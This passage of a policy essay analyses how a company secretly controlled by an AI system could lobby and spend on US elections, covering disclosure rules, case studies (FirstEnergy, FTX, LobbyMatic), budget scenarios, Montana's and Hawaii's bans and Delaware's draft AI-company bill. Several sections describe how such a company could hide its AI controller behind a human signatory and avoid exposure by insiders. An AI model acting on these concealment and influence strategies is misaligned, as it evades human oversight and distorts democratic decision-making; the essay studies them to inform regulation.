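The rule would work faster if the recipient had to see the statement before taking the money. A lobbying firm, super PAC or nonprofit would then have to refuse payment from a company that couldn't provide the statement, much as a bank refuses to open an account. In the worked example, the check would happen on 1 March, before the Senate vote, instead of depending on a reporter more than a year later. Recipients want the money, so some would accept a doubtful statement unless they faced a penalty for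 doing so.

None of this would cover the firms Kulveit and colleagues worry about, because the owners of those firms could truthfully say they hold every power the test requires, even if they never used those powers.

### The privacy objection

People who support unpopular causes have good reason to want privacy. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced violence.

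The Court extended that protection in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give the state's attorney general the names of their largest donors. The state promised to keep the names confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the donor forms online. The justices struck down the requirement by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to an important purpose, though it need not be the least restrictive rule possible. California had collected names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to investigate fraud.

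Opponents of stronger political disclosure rely heavily on *Bonta*, but that decision concerned charities in general, not election spending. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules for campaign advertising because voters can use the information to judge who is speaking. Since *Bonta*, a federal appeals court has upheld a San Francisco rule that requires some campaign advertisements to name the donors behind their main donors, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Lobbying disclosure has a separate precedent, a 1954 decision that Congress may find out who is paying people to influence it.

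An AI-controlled company has no private life to protect, but the government would have to question every company above the threshold to find the few that an AI system controlled. The burden would therefore fall mostly on people, including the owner of a small firm who quietly supports an abortion rights group in a conservative town.

The design of the rule could reduce that burden. The Corporate Transparency Act covered 32 million companies, most of which spend nothing on politics. Fewer than 16,000 organisations reported federal lobbying in 2025, and a $50,000 threshold would exclude many of those. It might also be enough to tell the public that an independent checker had confirmed a human decision-maker, without naming the person. That would protect the small-firm owner better than Arizona's law does. Somebody would still have to store the names, though, and California's failure to keep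 donors' names secure weighed against it in *Bonta*. A checker who confirmed each person's identity and powers and then kept only a record of the result would have much less to leak, but investigators would have less to work with if the statement later proved false.

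## How long bought influence lasts, and what survives exposure

Current disclosure rules would rarely reveal an AI controller, so an AI-controlled company might lobby for years before anyone found out. How long its influence lasted would depend mostly on what it had bought. A lobbyist's connection to a senator loses its value when the senator retires, while a clause in the tax code can remain in force for decades.

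### Access has to be renewed

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, tracked the revenue that former congressional staff brought in as lobbyists between 1998 and 2008. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator lost 24% of their revenue, compared with similar lobbyists whose former employers stayed. The loss was about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist. These lobbyists still knew as much about subjects such as tax law or drug patents, so the loss probably reflects what clients had been paying for access to the senator, which ended when the senator left.

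Lobbyists' revenue fell within six months of the senator's departure and was still about 20% lower three years later. The size of the loss depended on the senator's power. Lobbyists lost 36% if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee, 31% for the Appropriations Committee, and no detectable amount for neither. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues call such connections "a perishable asset". Only 88 lobbyists lost a connection to a senator, so the committee figures are rough. The study also measures what clients paid, which may be more than the access was worth to them.

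When a senator retired, the storage company would lose less than its lobbyist would, because it could hire someone connected to the successor. But it would have to keep paying for new connections, and it would lose access soon after it stopped paying.

Companies that lobby tend to keep lobbying. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2014), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, tracked 3,260 publicly traded American companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10% of them lobbied at all, but a company that lobbied one year had a 92% chance of lobbying the next. If that rate held every year, half the lobbying companies would still be lobbying after about eight years. In a typical year, 96% of lobbying spending came from companies that had also lobbied the year before.

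Part of the explanation is that large companies always have some reason to lobby. Kerr and colleagues allowed for size, research spending and other differences between companies, and still found that having lobbied the year before raised a company's chance of lobbying by 44 to 65 percentage points, depending on the method. They think companies keep lobbying because starting is expensive. A company new to lobbying has to find the right lobbyists, teach them its business and win officials' trust, and would have to repeat much of this if it stopped and came back.

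A second test came in 2004, when the annual limit on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, fell sharply because an earlier increase had expired. Companies that already lobbied on other subjects quickly began lobbying on visas, while most companies that depended heavily on the visas but had never lobbied still did not lobby. Among companies that lobbied in two consecutive years, 60% changed the issues they reported.

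An AI-controlled company could benefit from this flexibility. After several years of routine, honest lobbying about the tax treatment of servers, it would already have lobbyists and contacts if a legislature took up a bill on companies without human members. An AI system could probably learn the rules faster than a new manager does, which would make it easier to start lobbying but wouldn't shorten the time needed to earn officials' trust.

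### Why laws outlast the people who paid for them

A law does not need this kind of renewal. If the storage company got its exemption, repealing it would require the same majorities and presidential signature as passing it did, and legislators would have to spend time on a clause that few of them remembered. Other companies that relied on the exemption would also lobby to keep it.

*Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, a study of how Congress reverses itself, lists 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. Between 2013 and 2016 Congress held more than fifty votes on repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, but the act is still in force. These figures concern famous laws, which have determined opponents and defenders. A minor tax clause has fewer of both, so it might be easier to remove if anyone tried. Congress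 can also weaken a law without repealing it, by amending it or cutting its funding.

Legislators can take away this advantage by writing an expiry date into a law. The beneficiaries must then win again each time the law is due to expire, as the solar industry had to when its tax credit was about to run out in the Congress that Kang studied. Expiry dates would limit how long an AI-controlled company's gains could last, even if nobody identified the company. But they also give lobbyists a reason to return every few years.

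Some gains, however, are complete before anyone can reverse them. The 2004 tax holiday lasted only a year, but the companies that used it kept what they saved.

### FirstEnergy and Ohio's House Bill 6

The best-documented recent case of hidden corporate money buying a law comes from Ohio. FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Akron, wanted the state to subsidise two nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary. From 2017, the company and its affiliates paid about $60 million to Generation Now, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that the Republican legislator Larry Householder secretly controlled. According to Associated Press' *Jury deliberating in corruption trial of ex-FirstEnergy executives* (2026), FirstEnergy later admitted paying for the whole scheme. Householder got allies elected, became speaker of the Ohio House, got the subsidy passed and then defended it against a citizens' referendum with what AP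 calls a "dirty-tricks campaign".

The governor signed the law, House Bill 6, in July 2019. It promised the plants about $1 billion over ten years, according to WVXU's *Bribery trial for two former FirstEnergy executives underway in Akron* (2026). Law360's *Ex-FirstEnergy Execs Face New Bribery Charges After Mistrial* puts the bailout at $1.3 billion.

Ohioans could see Generation Now's advertisements but not who had paid for them. Insiders helped investigators connect the advertisements to the payer. Tyler Fehrman, who worked on the referendum campaign, told the FBI that the lobbyist Matt Borges, a former chairman of the state Republican Party, had offered him money for information about the campaign. Fehrman then recorded his conversations with Borges. In July 2020 agents arrested Householder, Borges and three others, a year after the law passed and more than three years after the first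 payment.

A judge blocked the charge for the nuclear subsidy before customers began paying it, and the legislature repealed that part of House Bill 6 in 2021. But the law also made customers support two coal plants, one in Ohio and one in Indiana. News 5 Cleveland's *FirstEnergy public corruption trial begins* reports that customers kept paying for the plants until mid-2025, five years after the arrests. The coal subsidy mainly benefited three other electricity companies, American Electric Power, Duke Energy and AES Ohio, which probably gave it defenders that the nuclear subsidy had lost. House Bill 6 had also weakened Ohio's requirements for renewable energy and energy efficiency, and the 2021 repeal did not reverse those changes.

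Householder won re-election in November 2020 while under indictment, and his colleagues did not expel him until the following June. A jury convicted him and Borges of racketeering in 2023. Householder received 20 years in prison and also faces state charges. Borges received five years and has already left prison.

FirstEnergy also had influence over Sam Randazzo, who became the state's chief utility regulator in 2019. The company has admitted paying him a $4.3 million bribe shortly before he took the job. In News 5 Cleveland's *'They bought people'*, prosecutors say one benefit was that FirstEnergy escaped a review of its prices that would probably have lowered them. Exposure ended the company's influence over Randazzo within months. He resigned in November 2020, after the FBI searched his home, and died in 2024 while awaiting trial.

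The cases against the executives are unfinished. Chuck Jones, the former chief executive, and Michael Dowling, a former senior vice president, went on trial in a state court in early 2026 on charges of bribing Randazzo. Both pleaded not guilty. Their lawyers said the $4.3 million was a legal settlement meant for Randazzo's clients, and that he stole it. The jury deadlocked in March, and a grand jury indicted both men again in June (Brown, 2026, *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial*). They also face federal racketeering charges.

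FirstEnergy spent $60 million on the scheme and later became liable for $680 million, more than eleven times as much. WVXU's *State wraps up its case in FirstEnergy trial* (2026) lists $230 million in an agreement with federal prosecutors, $180 million to shareholders, $20 million to settle the state's investigation and a $250 million penalty owed to customers. A penalty this large deters a company, whether people or an AI system run it, only if the company expects to be caught.

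### FTX's donations

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, donated openly but hid where the money came from. Federal prosecutors said its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, used more than $100 million of customers' deposits for political donations before the 2022 midterm elections. Some of the donations were made in the names of two executives. Nishad Singh gave mostly to Democrats and Ryan Salame to Republicans, so Bankman-Fried could support both parties while seeming to favour one. He told an interviewer that he had kept his own Republican donations "dark" because reporters would have disliked them.

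The usual public reports listed the gifts from Singh and Salame with the right amounts and dates. Nothing in the reports showed that the money belonged to FTX's customers, and it is not suspicious in itself for two rich young executives to become major donors.

The secret came out because the business failed. In November 2022 a news report raised doubts about the finances of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. When customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy nine days after the report. New managers took over the company's records, and Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues began helping prosecutors, who brought the first charges in December. Most of the donations were made in 2021 and 2022, so those had stayed hidden for two years at most.

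Singh and Salame pleaded guilty to campaign finance crimes, and Salame received seven and a half years in prison. Prosecutors dropped the campaign finance charge against Bankman-Fried because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him for it. He received 25 years for fraud.

Little of the influence FTX had bought survived its collapse. Its new managers asked politicians and committees to return the donations, and some did, but campaigns had already spent much of the money. Congress never voted on the bill Bankman-Fried had promoted, which would have given his preferred agency more authority over cryptocurrency. The super PAC he funded had spent more than $10 million on a candidate who lost an Oregon House primary.

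Other effects of FTX's spending were harder to undo. Candidates who had won with its help kept their seats. The crypto industry recovered politically within about two years, through Fairshake and its allies, and obtained a federal law on stablecoins in 2025. Other companies had wanted much the same legislation as FTX, so FTX's disgrace only delayed the effort to pass it. An AI-controlled company's political gains might also survive its exposure if its aims matched its industry's.

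### LobbyMatic

The third case involves much less money, but it shows how long people can do business with a company without knowing who runs it. LobbyMatic sold software that it said used AI to plan lobbying campaigns, write talking points and analyse bills. Its owners were Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, right-wing activists with fraud convictions, who used the names "Jay Klein" and "Bill Sanders". 404 Media, a technology news site, reports that they signed up Toyota as a customer.

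Four former employees told a Politico reporter who the two men really were, and he published the story in September 2024. The New Republic's *Notorious MAGA Fraudsters Back at It Again With New Scam* dates the company to 2022, so the false names lasted about two years. One of the employees said staff knew they were "never getting the full story", according to The Nation's *The Never-Ending Grift of DC Influence Peddling*.

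After the owners' names came out, reporters checked LobbyMatic's other claims. For months its advertising had used screenshots that showed large companies as clients. Among them, according to 404 Media's *AI Lobbying*, were Pfizer, Microsoft, Palantir, Home Depot and Lockheed Martin, and all five denied having worked with LobbyMatic. Anyone could have asked them earlier, but prospective customers seldom contact a supplier's other customers.

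There is no sign that LobbyMatic changed any law, so exposure probably destroyed little political influence. The company was also run by people, not by its software, but the way it was exposed is relevant here. Wohl and Burkman had to deal with their staff every day, and some of the staff worked out who they were. An AI system could deal with employees entirely by email and under the company's own name. The employees might notice that their manager never seemed to tire, but still have no secret to reveal.

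### Who found out

Insiders helped expose every case. Fehrman went to the FBI about House Bill 6, Singh and other colleagues explained FTX's donations to prosecutors, and LobbyMatic's former staff went to a reporter. FTX fell mainly because customers wanted their money back, and most of them had no interest in its politics. Routine political filings don't seem to have started any of these discoveries, although they did give prosecutors a list of FTX's gifts to check.

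The storage company would be harder to catch in these ways. It would be giving its own money, so it would have no customers to repay. If it kept to lawful lobbying, nobody would receive a bribe or report one. The insider best able to expose it would be the human signatory, who would know better than anyone that they don't make the decisions. But the signatory might see no need to tell anyone, because signing for the company isn't a crime. Paying signatories to come forward, as the Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report securities fraud, might change that. A memberless LLC might have no signatory, though its lawyer or bank could notice that no human ever gave an instruction.

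Concealment failed in all three cases, since successful concealment leaves no case to study. This makes hidden influence look shorter-lived than it is. Suppose 100 companies hide their political spending and five are caught, after two years on average. Someone who studied those five would conclude that such secrets last two years, even though the other 95 were never exposed. The cases also make insiders and bankruptcies look like more reliable safeguards than they may be, since nobody can count the companies that hid their spending and had neither.

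The same selection could exaggerate how much hidden money buys. Prosecutors and reporters have more reason to pursue a billion-dollar subsidy than a donation that achieved nothing, and many hidden campaigns probably fail without attracting attention. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how often concealment works or how much it gains, but they are better evidence of what happens after exposure. In Ohio, exposure quickly ended the benefit that the public associated with the crime, but took much longer to end the one that mainly helped other companies.

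### What $1 million, $20 million and $200 million could buy

No study has measured what budgets of these sizes achieve, so the comparison below needs some guesses, each marked with the word "assume". We first assume that the AI-controlled company spends lawfully and nobody identifies its controller.

| Budget | What it could plausibly buy | How long that could last |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Meetings with a few relevant offices, and a small chance of one technical clause in a federal law | Five years for the meetings, possibly decades for the clause |
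| $20 million | A permanent lobbying operation in Washington, or a strong position in one smaller state | Ten years or more in Washington, one or two elections in the state, possibly decades for any law |
| $200 million | A national election network, with a good chance of helping to block a bill and some chance of helping to pass a popular one | One or two elections for the network, possibly decades for any law |

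A budget of $1 million would pay a lobbying firm $50,000 a quarter for five years. Kang estimates that spending $66,000 in support of an energy policy raised its chances of becoming law by 0.017 percentage points. The company could afford 15 such attempts, which together would give it about one chance in 400 of changing an outcome. But energy policies are large and often contested. If a technical clause that nobody opposes were 100 times easier to obtain, each attempt would add 1.7 points, and the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.983¹⁵, or about 23%. The true chance of getting something into law could lie anywhere between these two estimates, or outside them.

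A company with $20 million could spend $2 million a year on federal lobbying for ten years, more than six times the average organisation's annual spending. It could hire several firms with connections to different committees, so that it would lose little access from any single retirement. If these contacts survive most changes of staff, the company would be well placed to defend existing law.

An AI-controlled company might gain more by concentrating on one state. The FirstEnergy affair cost about $60 million in a state of nearly 12 million people. If the cost of influencing a legislature rises in proportion to population, a similar effort in a state of three million would cost $15 million. But FirstEnergy's success depended on crimes, so a company spending the same money lawfully should expect to achieve less. A state campaign would matter most if the company wanted a law protecting companies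 without members, because under the internal affairs doctrine one state's law might be enough.

Crypto groups spent $170 million on the 2026 midterms, the closest comparison for a budget of $200 million. They had many allies in the House, but they failed to get their main bill through the Senate or keep Sherrod Brown out of it. We assume that an AI-controlled company could spend as skilfully and would get similar results. It could help pass a law that already had wide support, and it might frighten enough senators to block one. We also assume that legislators' fear fades after an election or two unless the company spends heavily again.

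Secrecy would probably fail first at $200 million. An unfamiliar company that gave that much would be one of the largest donors in the country, and reporters would investigate it at once. It could give through nonprofits, but dozens of lawyers, consultants and officers would handle the money, and any of them might wonder where it came from. Giving $1 million is ordinary enough that few people would ask about it.

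The company could also invest its capital and spend only the returns. If it earned 4% a year after inflation, it could spend $40,000 a year from a fund of $1 million, $800,000 from $20 million, or $8 million from $200 million. The $8 million is close to Microsoft's federal lobbying budget for 2025. A company run by people could do the same, but its owners would usually want the profits, and its managers would retire or change their minds. A memberless LLC has no owners to pay. It would still have to renew its access every year, but it would have the money to do so for as long as it existed.

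Exposure would affect the three budgets differently. The meetings that $1 million had paid for would stop, but a technical clause that competitors also used would probably survive, as Ohio's coal subsidy did for years. Legislators would have much more reason to repeal a law that people knew as the work of an AI-controlled company that had spent $200 million, especially if the law protected such companies. They would still need enough votes, and any senators the company had helped elect would also be voting.

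## Whether the law can bar an AI-controlled company from political spending

Repealing a law after a scandal can take years, so legislators might prefer to bar AI-controlled companies from political spending. Disclosure rules let a company keep spending as long as it files accurate reports. The closest existing model for a ban is the federal rule against foreign money in elections, which depends on who is behind a payment.

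### The ban on foreign money

Federal law bars foreign nationals from giving or spending money, directly or indirectly, in connection with any federal, state or local election, and bars anyone from soliciting or accepting such money from them. One part of the statute's definition of a foreign national covers any individual who is neither an American citizen or national nor a lawful permanent resident. The other part covers foreign governments and political parties, most people outside the United States, and companies organised under foreign law or with their principal place of business abroad.

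Lacking a nationality does not make an AI system a foreign national. The first part of the definition applies only to an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. The second part lists governments, parties, companies and other groups of people, and an AI system is none of these. The storage company would count as American because it is a Delaware LLC with its business in the United States. If the AI system ran in a data centre abroad, a prosecutor could argue that the company's principal place of business was also abroad. In other areas of law, courts look for the place from which a company's officers direct it, and it is unclear where that would be if software directed the company.

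An FEC regulation also bars foreign nationals from taking part, even indirectly, in an American company's decisions about election spending. In 2018, Wheatland Tube, an American subsidiary of the steel-tube maker Zekelman Industries, gave $1.75 million to a super PAC supporting Donald Trump. Campaign Legal Center complained that Barry Zekelman, the Canadian who controls Zekelman Industries, had been involved in the decision. In 2022, the FEC announced a penalty of $975,000, more than half the amount given.

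The same regulation would probably not apply if an AI system had made the decision, because it restricts only foreign nationals. It might still apply to a foreigner who set up the company. If a Canadian founder told the system which candidates to support and then gave up control, the FEC could find that he had indirectly taken part in the later donations. An American founder could lawfully give the same instructions.

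Congress could close this gap by letting a company spend on elections only if a citizen or permanent resident made the decision. Many American subsidiaries of foreign companies already work this way. The FEC lets them spend if the money comes from their American business and no foreign national helps decide how to use it.

Whether the courts would accept such a rule depends partly on *Bluman v. FEC* (2011). Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to give money to candidates and hand out flyers supporting Barack Obama's re-election. A panel of three federal judges upheld the ban that stopped him, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 2012 without an opinion. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote for the panel that the government may keep foreign citizens from voting, sitting on juries and holding many public offices, and that spending money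 to influence voters is part of the same process of self-government.

The ban has limits that would also matter for AI-controlled companies. The *Bluman* judges read the statute as allowing foreigners to pay for advertisements about issues, and they did not decide whether Congress could ban those too. The FEC has also interpreted the ban as covering candidate elections but not ballot measures, although some states, including Montana, have their own laws against foreign money in ballot measure campaigns.

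### Companies without the power to spend

Montana's voters approved a much broader ban, Initiative 194 (the Montana Plan), on 3 November 2026. Thomas reports in *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues* that it was passing with 65% of the vote the next morning. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Hawaii's governor had signed a similar law that applies from July 2027.

Both laws rest on the theory that a company has only the powers the state gives it. An ordinary campaign finance law regulates how companies use a power they already have, whereas under these laws the state never gave companies the power to spend on elections. The initiative's text, in the Montana Secretary of State's *The Montana Plan Act*, describes companies as creations of statute that exist only through powers the state extends to them. Chief Justice John Marshall expressed the same idea in 1819, when he wrote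 that a corporation, as a creature of law, has only the properties that its charter gives it.

Montana's ban stops "artificial persons", which include corporations and LLCs, from giving to candidates for state office or spending for or against state candidates and ballot questions. According to the law firm Holtzman Vogel's *Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending*, the ban covers any company that is organised in Montana, holds property there or does business there. Spending on a Montana election counts as doing business, so a Delaware company with no other connection to the state would come under the ban as soon as it bought an advertisement for or against a state candidate. Individuals, political committees, public corporations and the state itself are exempt.

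A company that breaks the rule loses its charter privileges in Montana, including limited liability and perpetual duration. To get them back, it must give up the full amount it spent and certify that it will obey the law, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections. The effect of these penalties on an AI-controlled company would depend on who owns it. A memberless LLC has no owners to be threatened by the loss of limited liability, so losing perpetual duration would matter more. If a company has a human owner in name only, the risk of personal liability might lead that owner to start monitoring what it does.

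Under Hawaii's version, the spending is also void and a company can lose its charter privileges. LobbyComply Blog's *Hawaii Governor Signs Bill on the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026) adds that if a court exempted companies from outside the state, the ban could end for Hawaiian companies too. This condition protects local businesses from having to stay silent while their out-of-state competitors run advertisements.

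Supporters of the laws argue that *Citizens United* doesn't settle the matter, because the Supreme Court was considering a restriction on companies that already had the power to speak. It never said that a state must grant that power. Russell Cleveland, who runs the Montana Plan, told the television station KTVQ that companies get their powers from the states, not the federal government. The people behind a company also keep their own rights, since they can still spend their own money or form a political committee.

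The opponents have the stronger case under existing precedent. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending on a referendum about income tax. Justice William Rehnquist dissented with an argument much like Montana's, that a state which creates companies for business need not let them take part in politics. No other justice joined his dissent. Kennedy's opinion in *Citizens United* also says that a state can't require companies to give up First Amendment rights in exchange for advantages such as limited liability. Initiative 194 takes away those advantages when a company spends on an election.

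Montana banned corporate election spending in 1912, after the mining magnates known as the Copper Kings had dominated its politics for decades, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2012. Montana's new theory is weakest for out-of-state companies, because the state did not create them. A state may set some conditions for outside companies that do business there, but Montana's definition bases its authority over a company on the same speech it wants to prevent.

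Shortly after the Montana vote, Holtzman Vogel counted at least two federal lawsuits against Hawaii's law, including one from the US Chamber of Commerce. In Montana, the president of the Kalispell Chamber of Commerce said the measure would make it harder for his organisation to campaign on local issues. That objection is reasonable, since a local chamber represents real shopkeepers, who may have joined because they can't afford their own campaign. Campaigners in Oregon nevertheless hope to put a version of the plan to voters in 2028.

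These laws cover only state elections, even if the courts uphold them. If Ohio had passed the same law, crypto groups could still have spent as they did on its 2026 U.S. Senate race, because Congress regulates federal elections.

### Would the First Amendment protect a company with no people in it?

A ban that covered only AI-controlled companies would have a better chance in court than Montana's. In *Citizens United*, Kennedy justified protecting corporate speech mainly by arguing that companies are associations of citizens, who don't lose their rights by acting together, and that voters have an interest in hearing what companies say.

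The first reason hardly fits a memberless LLC, since nobody has joined it. Its employees work for it but haven't combined their voices through it. Kennedy also thought that shareholders who disliked a company's political spending could correct it by voting, but a company without members has no such votes. In a separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that corporations have First Amendment rights because they are composed of human beings who have them. She also wondered whether a social media company still makes a protected choice if it lets an AI system decide which posts to remove. No other justice joined her opinion, and the case was about moderating posts, but her reasoning suggests that the people in a company matter to its First Amendment rights.

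This reasoning would be harder to apply to a company whose members exercise no control. Such a company could argue that it was an association of 5,000 citizens, and the government would have to show that none of them could influence it. Ordinary shareholders rarely influence a company's political spending either, so a court that required real control by members might put the rights of many large corporations in doubt. Most of the present justices would want to avoid that.

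An AI-controlled company has a better argument based on the interests of listeners. In *Bellotti*, the Court asked whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment was meant to protect, rather than starting with whether the speaker had rights. In 1965, it had struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it, because the law violated the readers' rights, even though the foreign authors may have had none. If the storage company published an advertisement about electricity prices, its figures could help voters whether a person or an AI system had calculated them.

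Legal scholars have applied this reasoning to AI for about a decade. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton, in *Siri-ously? Free Speech Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), found that existing First Amendment theory poses surprisingly few obstacles to protecting speech by advanced AI, because so much of that theory is based on the interests of listeners and distrust of government. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reached a similar result in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) without giving AI any rights. They argue that the First Amendment generally protects what an AI system writes because of the rights of the people who create the system, use it and read its output. If nobody controlled the system, only the readers' rights would remain as a basis for protection.

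Peter Salib disagrees, arguing in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking when a model produces text, because its developers don't choose or even know what it will say. His argument concerns laws that would make AI developers prevent dangerous outputs, but it seems to apply more strongly to a company that answers to nobody.

*Bluman* is the best evidence that listeners' interest in hearing speech isn't always enough to protect it. People in Central Park could have learned as much from Bluman's flyers as from a citizen's, but he still lost. Justice John Paul Stevens had pointed out in his *Citizens United* dissent that if the speaker's identity never mattered, the First Amendment would protect foreign wartime propaganda. The Court avoided that conclusion by affirming *Bluman*. A ban on political spending by AI-controlled companies would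 also deprive listeners of less than it might seem to, because any citizen who found a company's argument convincing could pay to repeat it.

The government would still have to explain why the ban was necessary, and after *Citizens United* it couldn't easily argue that the ban prevents corruption. It would probably argue, as in *Bluman*, that self-government belongs to the members of a political community and that an AI system is no more a member than a foreign citizen is. The company could reply that Kavanaugh, who wrote the *Bluman* opinion, counted American corporations as members even though they can't vote. Kavanaugh also wrote the 2026 *NRSC* ruling, which treats preventing corrupt exchanges as the only good reason for limiting campaign money. He would presumably say that *Bluman* concerned who may take part in elections and *NRSC* concerned how much they may spend, a distinction that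 would help the government defend the ban.

A narrow ban on campaign spending by companies with no human in control seems more likely than not to survive a legal challenge, though no court has considered one. Its chances would fall if it also covered advertisements about issues, because *Bluman* left open whether a ban could extend to those. They would fall further if the law defined AI control loosely. A law against spending "by AI" could apply to a shop owner who used an AI system to choose where to place a political advertisement, and that owner has First Amendment rights. A definition based on whether any person can stop the payment, switch off the system and take the profits would avoid most such cases.

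### What Delaware's draft permits

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would license companies managed by AI agents, called artificial intelligence companies (AICs). The bill contains nothing on lobbying, campaign donations or political advertising. An AIC may have "any lawful purpose" except banking, and it may do anything necessary or convenient to carry on its business within a purpose stated in its formation papers. The storage company could argue that lobbying for cheaper electricity is convenient to its business. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told the local news site Spotlight Delaware that an AIC can do "anything that a company can do".

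The committee that would run the trial could still attach conditions to its approval, presumably including a ban on political spending. An applicant might challenge that ban as a demand to give up free speech in return for a government benefit. The state would have a good reply, which is that the applicant could run the same business through an ordinary company.

Every AIC must have exactly one member, and it dissolves if it has none, so Bayern's memberless company couldn't be an AIC. The member can dissolve the AIC, change its AI agent and receive the AIC's profits. The applicant must also swear that it can terminate the agent. A human with these powers would be in control under the test above, even if the agent made every daily decision, so the AIC would not be an AI-controlled company.

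But the draft doesn't guarantee that a human has them. Only companies may apply for the trial, and the applicant becomes the AIC's member. The application must name a human contact, who need not own or control the applicant. One AIC can't be the member of another, but the text doesn't rule out an ordinary LLC that an AI system secretly controls. The committee may ask for any further information, so it could require applicants to identify their human owners, but writing that requirement into the bill would be safer.

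The agent must keep a signed record of each of its actions. Officials can inspect these records and share them with other agencies or a grand jury, but the public can't see them. Journalists would learn more from the company's name, which must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or "AIC". If the storage company registered this way, a lobbying report or a super PAC's list of donors would show that AI managed it.

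An AIC must also tell its counterparties that it is part of a temporary trial, who its member is and where they can complain. The draft defines counterparties as entities, excluding individuals, that enter into transactions with the AIC. A lobbying firm would therefore get the notice before signing a contract, but a senator's aide who took a meeting or a voter who saw an advertisement would not.

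Reports differ on whether the agent must have built-in limits. Fasken describes guardrails in the agent's software that make it check each action before taking it. The June draft doesn't require them, although it asks for a summary of the agent's structure, abilities and training. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, describes a very similar system as the product of Nay's company, Norm Ai. Fasken may have been describing that product or a later version of the plan. Such guardrails would stop political spending only if they included a rule against it.

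The draft's strongest safeguard is the power to shut down an AIC. Delaware's secretary of state could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to think the participant was about to break the law, go beyond its approved purpose or act against "public policy" or the interests of Delaware residents. The participant could appeal only to the committee, which the secretary of state chairs, and no court could review its decision. These powers would let officials act before an election instead of years afterwards. They would also let officials close a company because they disliked its advertisements, which would raise a serious First Amendment problem if people owned the company.

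The trial would last 30 months. According to Delaware Public Media, the state's AI Commission still had questions about the draft in late October and had not sent it to the legislature. The draft would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber to pass.

Congress has also begun to look at the plan. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that James Comer, the committee's chairman, asked the state to provide by 9 November documents going back to January 2025, including conversations with consultants and "internal AI chat logs". He was concerned about the protection from liability and about hidden interests that might use the rules to keep out competitors. Governor Matt Meyer pointed out that an election was days away and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down.

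Comer warned of possible federal legislation, but he will lose the chairmanship in January because Democrats won the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes many promises by the incoming majority to investigate AI companies, so the inquiry could continue under a new chair. Frank Burns, the Delaware legislator who criticised the plan, fears that Congress might take over company law entirely. That would hurt Delaware's budget, but it would end the competition between states that LoPucki blames for weak rules.

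### Laws against AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Idaho's 2022 law also denies it to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment, and Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to recognise legal personhood in anything on a similar list. These laws would stop a court from treating an AI system as the owner of a bank account or as a donor in its own right.

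Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood would do little about an AI-controlled company, because the company is already a legal person and the AI system doesn't need to be one. North Dakota's definition of a person excludes AI but includes organisations. If the storage company gave money to a candidate for governor there, the gift would legally come from an LLC, and the state's ordinary rules on company donations would apply.

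In 2025, Ohio legislators introduced a bill that addressed control more directly. It proposed to deny AI personhood and to bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Such a rule would conflict with Bayern's scheme, though the internal affairs doctrine might limit its effect on companies formed in other states.

### When the company hides its controller

A company that conceals its AI controller will have a human signatory and accurate filings. The table shows how each rule would apply to such a company and to one that openly says an AI system is in charge.

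| Rule | A company that is open about its AI controller | A company that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on foreign money | Probably not covered | Not covered, unless a foreigner also took part |
| Montana's and Hawaii's bans | Covered in state elections, if the courts uphold the laws | Covered in the same way |
| A ban on AI-controlled companies only | Covered | Covered, but only enforceable if someone identifies the controller |
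| Delaware's draft | Political spending allowed unless the committee forbids it | No effect, since registration is voluntary |
| Laws against AI personhood | Little effect | Little effect |

Montana's law is the only one here that would work equally well against both, because it applies to every company. An official who found the storage company's name in a campaign report would have evidence of a violation without needing to know who controlled the company. The ban also applies to nonprofit corporations, so in principle the company couldn't avoid it by funding one that bought the advertisements. France has barred companies from giving money to candidates and parties since 1995, and enforcing that rule doesn't require identifying the controller either.

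Montana's ban is easy to enforce because it is broad, but its breadth also makes it hard to defend in court, since it silences many companies and associations that people run. A ban on AI-controlled companies alone would be easier to defend but much harder to enforce, because enforcement would depend on what outsiders could learn about who controls a company. In Zekelman's case, anyone could find out that a Canadian controlled the parent company, so Campaign Legal Center had a reason to ask who had approved the gifts. Nobody would have a similar reason to ask about the storage company, because its signatory is human.

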